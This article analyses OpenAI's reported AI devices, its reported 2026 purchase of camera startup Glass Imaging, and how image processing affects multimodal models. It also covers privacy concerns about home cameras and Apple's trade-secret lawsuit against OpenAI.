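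The best-known camera specification of the phone Kuo expects is an image signal processor (ISP) with improved high-dynamic-range processing, for scenes with both very bright and very dark areas. According to MacRumors, its purpose is better "real-world sensing". Two AI processors would handle images and language at the same time. The pictures would apparently be for the AI agent at least as much as for the user's photo album.

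Part of Kuo's evidence is that Sunny Optical, a Chinese lens and camera manufacturer, has won component orders for two OpenAI devices, probably for camera modules. The devices could be the speaker and the phone, though Kuo's account doesn't rule out other pairs.

He first named Qualcomm as a possible chip supplier but now expects MediaTek to be the only one, with a customised version of its Dimensity 9600. He has also moved his estimate for mass production from 2028 to the first half of 2027. He projects that OpenAI, which has never sold a phone, will ship about 30 million over 2027 and 2028 if development stays on schedule.

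Ive and Altman had earlier said that they did not want to make a device with a screen, which is hard to reconcile with making a phone. They may have changed their minds or been talking only about the first product. Bloomberg's wording also doesn't make clear whether the smartphone's replacement would itself be a phone. There is reasonably good evidence that some mobile project exists, but its reported specifications come from one analyst.

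### Less certain devices

Several reports also mention glasses. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s first AI gadgets could be coming soon* compares them to Meta's Ray-Ban models, which already have cameras.

| Device | Reported by | Status | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendant or pin | Tom's Hardware, autumn 2025 (pin); Bloomberg, July 2026 (pendant) | Explored | Not mentioned |
| Glasses | Tom's Hardware, autumn 2025; The Information, February 2026 | Under consideration | Possible, so that the AI can interpret what the wearer sees |
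| Lamp | The Information, February 2026 | In development | Not mentioned |
| Earphones, code-named Sweetpea | Press reports, January 2026 | Possibly in development | Not mentioned |

According to MacRumors, the glasses, lamp and earphones are further off than the speaker and the phone, and OpenAI may cancel some of them. The filings in the iyO case don't rule out earphones or a pendant, because they concern only the first device. Tom's Hardware also mentions a digital voice recorder, and Bloomberg mentions an interest in home robots, but neither has been reported in any detail.

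OpenAI has already sold one hardware product, a $230 keypad called the Codex Micro that controls its coding agent, Codex. The keypad reached customers in July 2026. OpenAI made it with Work Louder, a small keyboard company, so its release is little evidence of whether the io team can mass-produce a speaker with a camera.

### Why OpenAI wants its own devices

*A letter from Sam & Jony* (Altman and Ive, 2025) argues that computers can now see and understand, but "our experience remains shaped by traditional products and interfaces". A person with a question about a broken tap has to take out a phone, open an app, photograph the tap and type. A device that already has the tap in view could skip most of those steps.

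Altman said on stage with Ive in November 2025 that the device would have "incredible contextual awareness of your whole life" and that people would come to trust it over time. This ambition explains the cameras better than a wish to compete with the iPhone's photographs. A microphone picks up what someone says, but software needs a camera to detect what is on the table or who has walked in.

Altman also presents the device as calmer than a smartphone. Ive's motive may be partly personal. Clive Grinyer, a friend who worked with him before Apple, told Forlini and Herrera that Ive feels some responsibility for the iPhone's consequences, such as screen addiction.

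OpenAI's commercial reason for building hardware is that it reaches people through products it does not control. On a phone, ChatGPT is an app, and Apple and Google decide what an app may do in the background and which data it may read from other apps. Both companies also have their own assistants to promote. Kuo argues that only a company that controls both the hardware and the operating system can offer a complete agent service. He also considers the phone the only device that captures a user's location, activity and communication as they happen.

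Forlini and Herrera argue that OpenAI also has a defensive motive. It is no longer the undisputed leader in language models, and people who own its hardware would have a reason to keep using its models even if a competitor's were as good. Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told them that OpenAI is "being forced to build hardware" to gain control over the user's experience.

The speaker would only partly meet this need. It would give OpenAI a direct connection to people at home, but they would still use an iPhone or an Android phone elsewhere. If the main goal is independence from Apple and Google, the phone matters much more than the speaker but is also less certain.

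### The record of earlier AI gadgets

Sceptics can point to earlier AI gadgets that failed. Humane, a startup founded by two former Apple employees, raised $241 million to make the AI Pin, a voice assistant that clipped onto a shirt. It sold poorly, and in 2025 HP bought the company for $116 million, though Humane had reportedly hoped for $1 billion. The Rabbit r1, a small handheld assistant, also flopped. Both gadgets had cameras that let owners ask about things in front of them, so adding a camera to an assistant is not enough to make people want it.

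The Humane case is especially awkward for OpenAI because Altman was an investor in Humane. Humane's founders also came from Apple, as does much of OpenAI's hardware team, and experience at Apple evidently does not guarantee a product that people want.

There are also doubts about OpenAI's choice of a smart speaker. *Smart speakers could help OpenAI lose even more money* (Bonifacic, 2026) argues that the product won't rescue the company's finances. At $300 to $400, it would also have to be clearly more useful than the ChatGPT app buyers already have on their phones. Sag considers this the biggest challenge.

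Supporters can reasonably argue that a speaker differs from Humane's AI Pin, a second gadget that people had to wear and charge even though it did less than their phones. A speaker stays at home, where many people already talk to one, and nobody has to wear it in public. OpenAI also controls the models behind its device, including its new voice technology, GPT-Live, whereas a startup has to build on other companies' models. OpenAI has far more money too, as the valuation of io alone was about 27 times the total Humane raised.

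Forlini and Herrera suggest that Ive may even benefit from the lack of an established design for AI devices. A former colleague told them that Ive pushed Apple's design team further than many thought necessary, and that the products were always better for it. Altman told employees that one prototype was "the coolest piece of technology that the world will have ever seen", but nobody outside the project has published a test of it.

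These answers do not address privacy, which may be the hardest objection because the camera makes the speaker useful but also gives people a reason to keep it out of a bedroom. Elena Wagenmans, whose company TAYA sells an AI necklace without an always-on mode, told Forlini and Herrera that people find it uncomfortable to have to ask whether a device is recording them. Her point is fair, though she sells a competing product. Gary Sheng, who runs an applied-AI agency, doubted that good design could make up for a lack of trust in OpenAI. Forlini and Herrera also note that OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman in 2023 for not being consistently candid.

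Owners' privacy depends partly on where the software analyses the pictures. If the speaker analysed them itself, it could send a short description to OpenAI's servers, such as "two onions and a pan", and delete the image. If it sent the images, owners would have to trust OpenAI with pictures of their homes. The more private option is harder to build because a battery-powered puck has little room for a large processor.

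## September 2026: the purchase, its price and what is confirmed

The Wall Street Journal published its story on 14 September. Its sources said OpenAI had quietly bought Glass Imaging in recent months, Constantin reports. Zhao's Chinese summary of the story, *OpenAI acquires "smartphone camera startup" Glass Imaging*, also describes a completed deal. The purchase could date from the spring or the summer. On 1 June PetaPixel quoted Attar as proud to see the software in a phone on sale, but that doesn't show that his company was still independent, since he could have kept giving interviews after a quiet sale.

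### One story and its repeats

Other outlets picked up the story within hours, but they add little evidence because almost everything they reported about the deal came from the Journal. *OpenAI reportedly acquires AI camera startup Glass Imaging for more than US$300M* (Chen, 2026), for example, attributes the news only to the Journal. The valuation has weaker support than the sale, because only some of the Journal's sources gave it, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI buys smartphone camera startup Glass Imaging*. Constantin took the earlier valuation of about $100 million from The Information, which had taken it from the Journal.

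OpenAI did not immediately reply to TechCrunch's request for comment. Halperin (2026), in *Report: OpenAI secretly bought an Israeli-American startup for $300 million*, wrote that Glass Imaging does much of its research and algorithm work at a development centre in Israel.

In the Israeli newspaper Globes, Gilad (2026) wrote in *The entrepreneur who was born in Afula and sold a startup to OpenAI for $300 million* that Attar will develop a camera for one of OpenAI's future devices. The evening before, Weisberg (2026) had reported in the same newspaper, in *Ziv Attar's Israeli startup sold to OpenAI for over $300 million*, that OpenAI's plans for the technology were unclear. Gilad may have spoken to someone who knew more, or may have inferred the camera project from OpenAI's hardware plans. The profile's introduction names no source for the claim, so it is plausible but not established.

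Some later reports were less precise. Sunil (2026), in *OpenAI buys smartphone camera maker Glass Imaging for $300 million*, gave the price as $300 million instead of "more than $300 million" and called the software company a camera maker. Begeek's *Glass Imaging* (2026) described the sum as an investment of about €277 million. An investment would have left the money in Glass Imaging's accounts, while a purchase pays its shareholders.

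OpenAI had still not publicly confirmed the deal on 19 September, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI buys the team behind the iPhone's Portrait Mode* (2026). A false report would be easy to deny, so five days without a denial make the story slightly more likely to be true, but only slightly, since OpenAI also didn't answer WIRED's questions about Opal.

Buyers often confirm a purchase without disclosing the terms. Apple did so in January 2026 when it bought Q.ai, an Israeli imaging and audio startup, according to Ynetnews' *Apple acquires Israeli AI startup q.ai in second deal with PrimeSense founder*. Q.ai stayed silent, but Eden Shochat, an early investor and board member, published an article about the sale, according to Globes' *Q.ai*. No such article by Glass Imaging's investors is known.

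Official filings are unlikely to confirm the price soon. As a private company, OpenAI does not have to publish its accounts. US law requires buyers to notify the antitrust authorities of many purchases of this size, but the authorities keep those notices confidential. According to Zhao, OpenAI was preparing a stock-market listing for 2027. The prospectus would include audited accounts, which may show the price, but OpenAI might report a $300 million purchase only as part of a total for several small ones.

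| Matter | What is known by 19 September 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Founders, funding rounds, first phone | Documented | Public announcements and a phone on sale |
| Sale to OpenAI | Reported | The Journal's unnamed sources |
| Valuation above $300 million | Reported | Some of those sources |
| Closing date | "Recent months" | The Journal's unnamed sources |
| Cash or stock | Unknown | |
| Number of staff who moved, and their managers | Unknown | |
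| Retention terms | Unknown | |
| Ownership of the patents | Probably OpenAI, through Glass Imaging | Inference from a purchase of the whole company |

The last row depends on the form of the deal. If OpenAI bought Glass Imaging's shares, it owns the startup, which still owns whatever patents it had before. If OpenAI bought only selected assets, the contract would have to list the patents for OpenAI to own them. Tang Tan's hardware group is the natural place for a camera team, but nobody has reported that Attar or Bishop works there.

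### Three ratios

The reported valuation is more than three times the 2025 figure. It is also about ten times the $31.5 million that investors had put in, and a little under 5% of the valuation of io:

300 / 100 = 3

300 / 31.5 ≈ 9.5

300 / 6,500 ≈ 4.6%

All three results are minimums, because the sources said "more than" $300 million. The $100 million is a round figure, so the first ratio could easily be off by a few tenths.

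Investors' gains depend on the share of the company they held, so the ten-fold ratio doesn't mean they made ten times their money. Those who put in $20 million in May 2025 would have owned 20% of Glass Imaging if the $100 million valuation included their money. At a sale price of $300 million, that share would be worth $60 million, or three times what they paid. If the valuation excluded their money, they would have owned 20 / 120, or about 17%, and would receive $50 million. Both results assume that the company issued no further shares and that nobody had a right to be paid first.

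The increase came within 16 months at most. Glass Imaging made real advances in that time, including the first phone on sale with its software, but OpenAI must have valued the company for something other than its existing sales. Attar's remarks about cost suggest a licence fee of a few dollars per phone. At $4, Glass Imaging would have to license its software for 75 million phones to take in $300 million, before paying its own costs.

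### Why the valuation is not a cash figure

A valuation is the price of the whole company, however and whenever the buyer pays, so it can differ greatly from the cash paid. When OpenAI bought io, for example, it already owned part of the company and paid for the rest in stock. It may have paid for Glass Imaging in stock too, though no report gives the form of payment. It is less likely to have already owned a stake in Glass Imaging, because it is not among the backers that Constantin lists from the startup's website.

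Buyers also tend to delay part of the payment. They may release stock to the founders and engineers over several years, on condition that they stay. They may hold some money back in case the startup turns out to have hidden debts or legal problems, or promise a further sum if the team meets a target. An invented example with a total of $300 million could look like this:

| Part of the price | Amount ($ million) | When the sellers receive it |
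|---|---|---|
| Cash | 60 | At closing |
| OpenAI stock | 150 | At closing |
| OpenAI stock for staff who stay | 60 | Over four years |
| Bonus for finishing a product | 30 | Only if they finish it |

People familiar with such a deal could truthfully describe it as worth $300 million, although OpenAI would have paid only $60 million of that in cash. If half the staff left at once and the product failed, the sellers would receive $240 million (60 + 150 + 30).

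Payment in stock would also make the price less certain. At the $300 billion valuation that Quartz gave for OpenAI in May 2025, $300 million is 0.1% of the company, so it would barely dilute other shareholders. The sellers of Glass Imaging, however, would have a large sum in one private company and wouldn't know how much they would get for the shares until they could sell them. If OpenAI's value had fallen by a third by then, their $300 million would have become $200 million.

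### Other buyers of camera companies

Camera and imaging startups have sold for very different amounts:

| Company | Buyer | Year | Reported value | Main technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeSense | Apple | 2013 | About $350 million | 3D sensors |
| LinX | Apple | 2015 | About $20 million | Cameras with several lenses |
| Q.ai | Apple | 2026 | $1.6 billion or $2 billion | Imaging and machine learning |
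| Glass Imaging | OpenAI | 2026 | More than $300 million | Neural ISP |

Attar's second company sold for about 15 times as much as his first. In both sales, a large device company, or one that wants to become one, bought a small supplier of camera technology before the supplier's products were widely used.

PrimeSense, which had developed a 3D sensor for game consoles, is the closest match in price before adjusting for inflation. Apple bought it for $350 million, or roughly $500 million in today's money. Apple turned the technology into Face ID, which came out in 2017, four years after the purchase, so even a successful camera purchase may take a long time to reach customers.

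The differing figures for Q.ai show the risk of relying on a single report of a price. A source familiar with the deal put its value at about $1.6 billion, while the Financial Times put it at about $2 billion, according to J-Wire's *Apple buys Israeli startup in its second-largest deal* (2026). The $400 million difference is larger than the entire reported valuation of Glass Imaging. Sources may differ on what they include in the price, such as later payments to staff.

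Investors took most of the $350 million paid for PrimeSense, while Q.ai's founders and employees shared about $1 billion, according to Globes' *Q.ai founders, employees share $1b from Apple exit*. That is between half and five-eighths of Q.ai's price, depending on which valuation is right. It is not known how the proceeds from the sale of Glass Imaging were shared.

### Did OpenAI mainly buy people?

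Technology companies sometimes buy a startup mostly to hire its staff. OpenAI had bought io for much the same reason, and it often recruits from Apple, where Attar and Bishop used to work.

The price per employee doesn't settle the question because Glass Imaging's headcount when it was sold is unknown. It had a core team of about six in 2022, and seven of its employees co-wrote the small-pixel study in 2026. If it had grown to 30 people, OpenAI paid at least $10 million per person. That would be far less than the nearly $120 million per person at io, but far more than hiring usually costs. $300 million would pay for 750 of the largest retention bonuses that Apple offered its iPhone designers.

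The price also looks high for a software licence. At $4 a phone, licensing GlassAI for the 30 million phones that Kuo projects would cost $120 million, well under half the reported valuation, and OpenAI could have paid as it sold the phones. If OpenAI wanted only the software Glass Imaging already offered, a licence would have been cheaper and less risky. Buying the company makes more sense if OpenAI also wanted to keep the technology from competitors, design lenses and neural networks together, or have the engineers work on cameras for other devices.

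The staff and the technology are hard to price separately. To use GlassAI on its own cameras, OpenAI needs the laboratory, the training software and people who know how to run them. The secrecy around the measuring procedure makes those people harder to replace, but without their tools they would have to rebuild several years of work. Most likely, OpenAI paid for a working team together with its equipment and code, and would have paid much less for the team or the technology alone.

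Retention terms would be the best evidence for or against this view. If much of the $300 million goes only to employees who stay, OpenAI was paying largely for people. If nearly all of it went to Glass Imaging's shareholders at closing, OpenAI was paying for the company as it stood.

Glass Imaging's development centre in Israel may not fit OpenAI's plans. In July 2026, sources close to OpenAI said it had no plans to open an office in Israel or to hire a manager for that country alone, according to Globes' *OpenAI to manage Israel operations from abroad* (2026). OpenAI could keep the centre as a branch of Glass Imaging, let its staff work remotely or ask them to move. If much of the algorithm work happens there, losing those engineers would make the purchase much less valuable. OpenAI may also have changed its plans since July, or the sources may not have known about the deal.

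### Honor, Qualcomm and future customers

Honor is the only phone maker known to sell a phone with GlassAI. The software is designed to run on the phone's own chip, so the Honor 600s already sold should keep their zoom whoever owns Glass Imaging. But Honor cannot train a network for a new camera without Glass Imaging's laboratory. Unless OpenAI keeps supplying the software, Honor would have to go back to its own processing or find another supplier for its next phone.

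It is not publicly known how long Honor's licence lasts or whether Honor can end the contract if Glass Imaging changes hands. OpenAI has some reason to keep to the existing agreement, since breaking it could bring a lawsuit over a small sum. It has less reason to sign a new one if it intends to sell its own phone, because it would be improving a competitor's camera. Honor also has reason to be cautious, because an outside camera supplier learns details of a phone months before its launch.

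Qualcomm has less at stake. It hosted demonstrations of GlassAI, which showed what its Snapdragon chips could do, but there is no report that it licensed the software or built it into the chips. Other phone makers that use Snapdragon chips lose a possible supplier if Glass Imaging stops taking customers. Glass Imaging also tailored its video network to Qualcomm's chip, and that work may be of limited direct use to OpenAI. Kuo now expects OpenAI's phone to use a MediaTek chip, which would require the engineers to adapt the network again.

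Besides phones, the startup had pitched GlassAI for drones, wearables and other small cameras, according to Riley, but no customers for these are known. Its website was still online on 15 September, when Constantin cited its description of GlassAI. This doesn't show that a drone maker could still order the software, because a page can stay online long after a company stops selling.

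## What the camera technology could do in OpenAI's devices

OpenAI has not disclosed what it wants Glass Imaging's technology for, as Lin (2026) noted in *OpenAI reportedly buys Glass Imaging*. GlassAI could help meet the different camera needs of OpenAI's reported devices. A phone has to take pictures its owner likes, a pendant needs a camera small enough to wear, and a speaker that answers questions about a kitchen needs pictures that an AI model can interpret.

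### Photographs for people

GlassAI already improves photographs in the Honor 600, so this use carries the least technical risk. Photo quality hardly matters in the speaker, which has no screen for framing a picture or viewing it. An owner could view the pictures in an app, but nobody has reported such a feature.

A phone is different because buyers compare cameras, and OpenAI would be competing with companies that have many years of practice. *OpenAI's Reported AI Phone* (Ofonagoro, 2026) cites a Chinese report that the phone could reach the market in late 2027 or 2028. That leaves ample time to train GlassAI for the phone's cameras, but OpenAI could have licensed the software, as Honor did, instead of buying the company.

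### A smaller or cheaper camera

Designing the lens, sensor, chip and model together, as Huxiu expects OpenAI to do, could also make the company's cameras smaller. According to ifeng's *Altman: I don't like smart glasses* (2026), Altman has said that some AI devices belong on a desk, some in a pocket and some on the body, and that OpenAI will release them one by one.

Tony Fadell, who helped create the iPod and the iPhone, expects a companion device that amounts to "a stripped-out smartphone without a screen". He told Edwards (2026), in *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device*, that it would collect data with its own sensors and send it through the owner's phone. Fadell doesn't work for OpenAI and was speculating about the device's form.

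The reported speaker is 2.5 cm thick, so an ordinary phone camera would fit. A pendant would gain more from a smaller camera, but software can't replace the light that a small camera loses. Halving every dimension of a camera while keeping the same F-number and field of view cuts both the sensor area and the light it collects to a quarter. That doubles the relative noise, and correcting a poor lens in software amplifies that noise. Software correction should therefore work much better outdoors than in a living room at night.

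Attar estimates that equivalent hardware would cost more than $20 a device. If OpenAI saved $20 on each device, it would recover $300 million after 15 million devices, half the number of phones Kuo projects. This assumes that OpenAI would otherwise have paid for the better hardware and that the co-designed lenses work in mass production. So far, Glass Imaging has shown only simulations and prototypes.

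### How a model takes in a picture

The third use is giving an AI model better input. In Lin's example of a repair, the owner could show the device a part and an error message instead of describing them. For this to work, the camera has to capture the details and the model has to interpret them correctly.

A multimodal model, one that accepts pictures as well as text, rarely works with a photograph at full size. Software first shrinks any picture that exceeds a size limit, then cuts it into square patches. In the usual design, the model converts the colour values of each patch into a list of numbers and processes these lists alongside the ones for words. More patches require more computation, so developers limit their number.

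In OpenAI's system, a patch is 32 pixels wide and contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000 × 6,000-pixel picture sent to its model GPT-5.6. At the "original" setting, the picture makes 188 × 188 = 35,344 patches. This exceeds the limit of 30,000, so the system rejects the picture instead of shrinking it. At the "high" setting, the system shrinks the picture to 1,600 × 1,600 pixels, or 2,500 patches, which leaves 7% of the original number of pixels.

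Anthropic's Claude models use 28-pixel patches. The standard tier allows 1,568 patches and 1,568 pixels on the longer side, and the high-resolution tier allows 4,784 patches and 2,576 pixels. *Resize parameter for gpt-4-vision-preview*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes an older system with tighter limits, which fitted a picture into a 2,048-pixel square and then shrank its shorter side to 768 pixels. These rules all apply to outside developers, and OpenAI could choose others for its own devices.

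### A line of print across a room

Suppose a camera 3 m from a kitchen wall captures a 4 m width of it, roughly the view of a phone's main camera. In a 4,000 × 3,000 pixel picture, each pixel covers 1 mm of the wall. A capital letter in 12-point type, a common size in books, is about 3 mm tall, so it takes up about 3 pixels in height. The table shows what remains after resizing.

| Model and setting | Picture width (pixels) | 3 mm letter, book (pixels) | 10 mm letter, large label (pixels) | 25 mm letter, poster (pixels) |
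|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, "original" | 4,000 | 3.0 | 10 | 25 |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | 2,210 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6, "high" | 1,830 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 11 |
| Claude, standard tier | 1,270 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4 with vision, "high" | 1,024 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 |

Old dot-matrix displays typically drew capitals seven pixels tall, which is a reasonable guide to how large letters must be to tell them apart easily. By that measure, the poster is readable at almost every setting, with or without a better ISP. The book is unreadable even at full size because the sensor put too few pixels on each letter. The label is readable only at full size, so GlassAI's extra sharpness could help there, but shrinking the picture would remove it.

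Resizing also reduces the difference between a poor ISP's soft, noisy photograph and a crisp, clean one before the model processes either. At GPT-5.6's "high" setting, a blur 3 pixels wide shrinks to 1.4 pixels, and each new pixel averages nearly five old ones. This averaging cuts random noise by a factor of about 2.2 if the errors in neighbouring pixels are independent.

The device can avoid this loss by cropping. An 800 × 600-pixel crop around the label makes only 475 patches and needs no shrinking, so the letters stay 10 pixels tall.

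Cropping also makes a sensor with more pixels useful. On a 200-megapixel sensor like the Honor 600's, which is about 16,000 pixels wide, the letters in the book would be 12 pixels tall. The whole picture would have over six times as many patches as OpenAI accepts, but a crop of 1,600 × 1,600 pixels would fit within the limit of even the "high" setting. The crop would cover 40 × 40 cm of the wall, enough for an open cookbook. At this scale the lens's blur spreads over several pixels, and GlassAI's correction would make a visible difference.

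The third use therefore depends on the ISP, on software that finds the text and crops to it, and on the speaker's sensor, whose resolution nobody has reported.

### Do clearer pictures lead to better answers?

Higher image resolution can make a model's answers more accurate. In a recent test reported in *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, Pola ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on MMMU-Pro Vision, a benchmark of university-level questions in which the question is part of the picture. The model answered 79.0% correctly with the "auto" detail setting and 65.2% with "low", which shrinks the pictures more.

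The model did 1.6 times as much reasoning to make up for the smaller pictures, and this raised the cost per question from 4.5 to 5.1 cents. OpenAI pays for the computing behind its own devices, so better pictures could save it money even when the model would eventually find the answer without them.

The test is weaker evidence about GlassAI than it may seem, because Pola changed the number of pixels rather than camera quality. Being able to read small print also helps on the benchmark's questions, but a speaker that only has to recognise a pan needs far fewer pixels.

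*Physics vs. Learned Priors*, a 2022 review by Klinghoffer, Somasundaram and colleagues, describes an experiment relevant to noise. Diamond and colleagues trained a neural ISP together with a recognition network. Training the recognition network directly on RAW data, without an ISP, gave worse results than using either a conventional or a neural ISP. The neural ISP helped most in low light, where conventional ones produced poorer pictures. This suggests that a neural ISP could help a camera that has to work in a dim room, but the result may not carry over to today's multimodal models, which are far larger and train on far more pictures.

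Language models can also compensate for poor pictures by guessing. A model that can make out "tom_to" on a tin can easily fill in the missing letter. It can't reliably guess an unreadable digit in a serial number or in the dose on a medicine bottle, because other digits would also make sense.

Nobody has published a test of whether GlassAI improves a multimodal model's answers, and Lin rightly leaves the question to tests of a real product. A fair test would photograph random letters and numbers at several light levels, process the same RAW files with GlassAI and with a good traditional ISP, crop both versions identically, and ask the model the same questions about each.

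### A network trained for the model

GlassAI is trained to produce pictures that match a clean original, but an AI model might answer questions more accurately from pictures with exaggerated edges or odd colours that a person would dislike. Engineers can train for this by measuring error as the number of mistakes in the model's answers, instead of the usual difference between picture and scene.

This is awkward with an ordinary ISP because its maker keeps the inner workings secret, so engineers can't calculate how each of its hundreds of settings affects the result. Klinghoffer and colleagues describe how Tseng's team got around this by running RAW images through a hardware ISP with randomly chosen settings and training a neural network to imitate its output. The team could then calculate how each setting affected the imitation and adjust the settings for a task such as object detection.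 In a system for cars, Robidoux and colleagues alternately searched for better sensor and ISP settings and retrained the object-detection network.

A neural ISP needs no imitation, because engineers can trace an error in the answer back through the model and the picture to the ISP's own weights. This requires access to the model's internals, which OpenAI has for its own models but does not give to outside companies, so Glass Imaging could not have done it with GPT-5.6 by itself. Of the three uses, this one gives OpenAI the best reason to own the company instead of licensing its software.

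Training the network for a particular AI model has two drawbacks. OpenAI replaces its models often, and a network trained for one model may work less well with the next, so OpenAI would have to retrain it and update the devices. The training could also reward the network for inventing detail, if its sharp guesses at blurred letters are usually right.

Huxiu considers faithful pictures the main reason for the purchase, because an AI agent that acts on false detail will do the wrong thing. It cites no inside source for this motive, but the argument is sound. A model can ask the owner to hold a bottle closer if a digit on the label is blurred, but it has no reason to ask if the picture shows a sharp 8 where the label has a 3.

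### Battery and heat

No report gives the speaker's battery size or its chip's power use, so only a rough estimate is possible. This one assumes a 10-watt-hour battery, about half the capacity of a large phone's, and a chip that performs 5 trillion multiply-adds per joule. The network from the small-pixel study needs 0.9 trillion multiply-adds per megapixel, so it would use about 2.2 joules on a 12-megapixel picture.

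| Use | Power for the network | Battery life, counting only the network |
|---|---|---|
| One 12-megapixel picture a minute | 0.04 W | About 280 hours |
| One 12-megapixel picture a second | 2.2 W | 4.6 hours |
| 4K video, much lighter network | 4 W | 2.5 hours |
| 4K video, full network | 45 W | 13 minutes |

Occasional pictures would use little of the battery, but continuous video would drain it. A charger would solve that problem, but the device would still heat up. An object in still air loses roughly 10 watts per square metre for each degree it is above room temperature. The reported puck has about 150 cm² of surface, so at 4 watts it would settle about 27 °C above room temperature, which is unpleasantly hot to pick up. A pendant with 20 cm² of surface would become 10 °C warmer than the air at only about 0.2 watts, which is enough power to process roughly one megapixel a second with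 the full network.

A practical device would therefore keep the main camera off most of the time. A microphone or a small low-power sensor could wake it when the owner asks a question. The device could also save energy by not restoring pixels that the resizing will discard. If the sensor combined pixels first, the device would process 2.5 megapixels instead of 12, a reduction of almost 80%.

### On the device or on a server

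Ten 12-megapixel RAW frames at two bytes per pixel come to 240 MB, which would take 19 seconds to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. A finished 2.5-megapixel JPEG is usually about 1 MB or less and would take about a tenth of a second. It therefore makes sense to run GlassAI on the device and send the finished image to the large AI model on a server.

Fadell thinks OpenAI also wants to move some of the AI model's own work onto devices, because many simple tasks don't need a server. The cost of analysing pictures is one reason to do this. An example in OpenAI's calculator uses a price of $4 per million tokens (the units in which it bills input) and 1.2 tokens per patch, so a 2,500-patch picture costs 1.2 cents. One picture a minute for 16 hours would cost $11.52 a day, or about $54 if the pictures were full-size 12-megapixel ones. OpenAI's own costs are presumably well below what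 it charges developers, but the price of a $300 speaker still wouldn't cover them for long. A small model on the device could discard the many pictures in which nothing has changed.

### People who didn't choose the camera

The person who buys the speaker chooses to have a camera in the home, but guests, children and cleaners do not. A better camera makes this privacy problem worse, because one that can capture legible text from a cookbook 3 m away can also capture it from a bank statement on the table.

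Fadell's explanation of OpenAI's hardware plans strengthens the objection. He argues that AI gives better answers when it has more context, but that Apple's privacy rules keep this information from OpenAI. The company therefore has to rebuild the phone's cameras, microphones and other sensors in its own device, he says. "It's really to get around all the restrictions", he told Edwards. If he is right, the device's owners would lose a protection they have on an iPhone and depend on whatever rules OpenAI set for itself.

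Altman has objected to wearable cameras. "I find it very uncomfortable talking to people with a camera and a light," he said in an interview that Pero (2026) quotes in *Looks Like Smart Glasses Are a 'No' for OpenAI*. Pero concludes that OpenAI is unlikely to make smart glasses soon, but Altman's objection also applies to a pendant or pin with a camera. Others share it, and some venues plan to ban smart glasses, ifeng reports. Many buyers don't mind, though, since EssilorLuxottica, which makes glasses with Meta, sold more than seven million pairs of AI glasses in 2025.

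The usual first response is an indicator light. It works best if the camera's power runs through it, so software can't turn on one without the other. But a light only informs people, and Lin asks whether someone facing the camera can also refuse. Altman's remark suggests the light can even add to the discomfort. In a home, people soon stop noticing a light that is on all day.

Processing pictures on the device offers stronger protection, provided the pictures stay there. GlassAI doesn't ensure this because, as Lin points out, the ISP can run locally while the AI model runs elsewhere. Even a short text description, such as "Two adults arguing, one child present", may be more sensitive than the photograph.

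Limits on storage reduce the harm from a leak or a later change of policy, but owners can't check that a company has deleted anything, and a court can order it to keep records. The company Even Realities avoids all these problems by leaving the camera out of its smart glasses, a choice its chief executive described to Pero as a matter of principle. OpenAI could choose a middle option, such as a shutter over the lens or a sensor too coarse to make letters legible, though the coarse sensor would lose much of GlassAI's benefit.

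Nobody has reported that OpenAI has publicly promised to include a camera indicator light, keep pictures on the device or limit how long it stores them. The speaker's reported lights show when it is listening, not when its camera is on.

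## July to December 2026: Apple's trade-secret case and the launch timetable

On 10 July 2026, two months before the Journal reported the Glass Imaging purchase, Apple sued OpenAI, io and two former Apple employees over how OpenAI had built its hardware business. The former employees are Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who moved to OpenAI in January. Apple alleges a coordinated scheme to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer devices, according to Law360's *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft*. Jony Ive is not a defendant, as Forlini notes in *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (2026).

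Apple and OpenAI remain partners. Apple has offered ChatGPT through Siri since 2024 and says that agreement has nothing to do with the case, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026).

### What Apple has to prove

A patent gives an inventor a monopoly for about 20 years in return for publishing the invention. A trade secret has no time limit, but its owner has no claim against a competitor who discovers the same thing independently or works it out by taking a product apart.

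Four of the six claims in Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) rest on the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act. Under the Act, Apple must show that it had information that was valuable because competitors didn't know it, and that it took reasonable steps to keep that information secret. It must also show that someone misappropriated the secret, either by acquiring it improperly, for example through theft or deceit, or by using or disclosing it without permission. That person must have known, or had reason to know, that they had no right to it.

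In the other two claims, Apple accuses Liu and Tan of breaking the confidentiality agreements they signed as Apple employees. Apple wants damages, the return of its property and an order against further use of its secrets. If a jury finds wilful and malicious misappropriation, the court can add a penalty of up to twice the damages.

### Files, parts and a metal finish

Apple's most detailed accusations concern Liu. Apple alleges that he kept a work laptop when he left on 22 January. It says that in February he discovered that a software fault still let him into Apple's file storage, and that over several weeks he downloaded dozens of confidential files, including one describing how Apple makes and tests the main circuit boards of its devices. Apple also says he coached a colleague who was still at Apple on copying files without alerting its security team.

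Apple accuses Tan of using its internal code names to question job candidates about unreleased products. He also allegedly told candidates to bring parts they had worked on, such as batteries and circuit boards, to "show and tell" sessions. Apple also says Tan and his colleagues gave recruits an internal document about its security checks on departing staff before the recruits resigned.

Apple says an outside company that does industrial design work for it carried out a secret metal-finishing process for OpenAI because OpenAI and its associates had led the company to believe that Apple agreed. The table compares this allegation with the requirements of the Act. The last column lists possible weak points, which are not necessarily OpenAI's arguments.

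| Requirement | Apple's allegation | Where the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A valuable secret | Apple spent many years developing a process with several steps, which gives its products their look and feel | Other manufacturers already use the same steps |
| Reasonable protection | Contracts stopped the partner from doing this work for anyone else | The contracts don't cover this process |
| Misappropriation | The partner used the process for OpenAI after being misled | The partner used a different process, or nobody misled it |
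| Knowledge | Tan and other former Apple executives knew about the restrictions | The people who dealt with the partner did not know |

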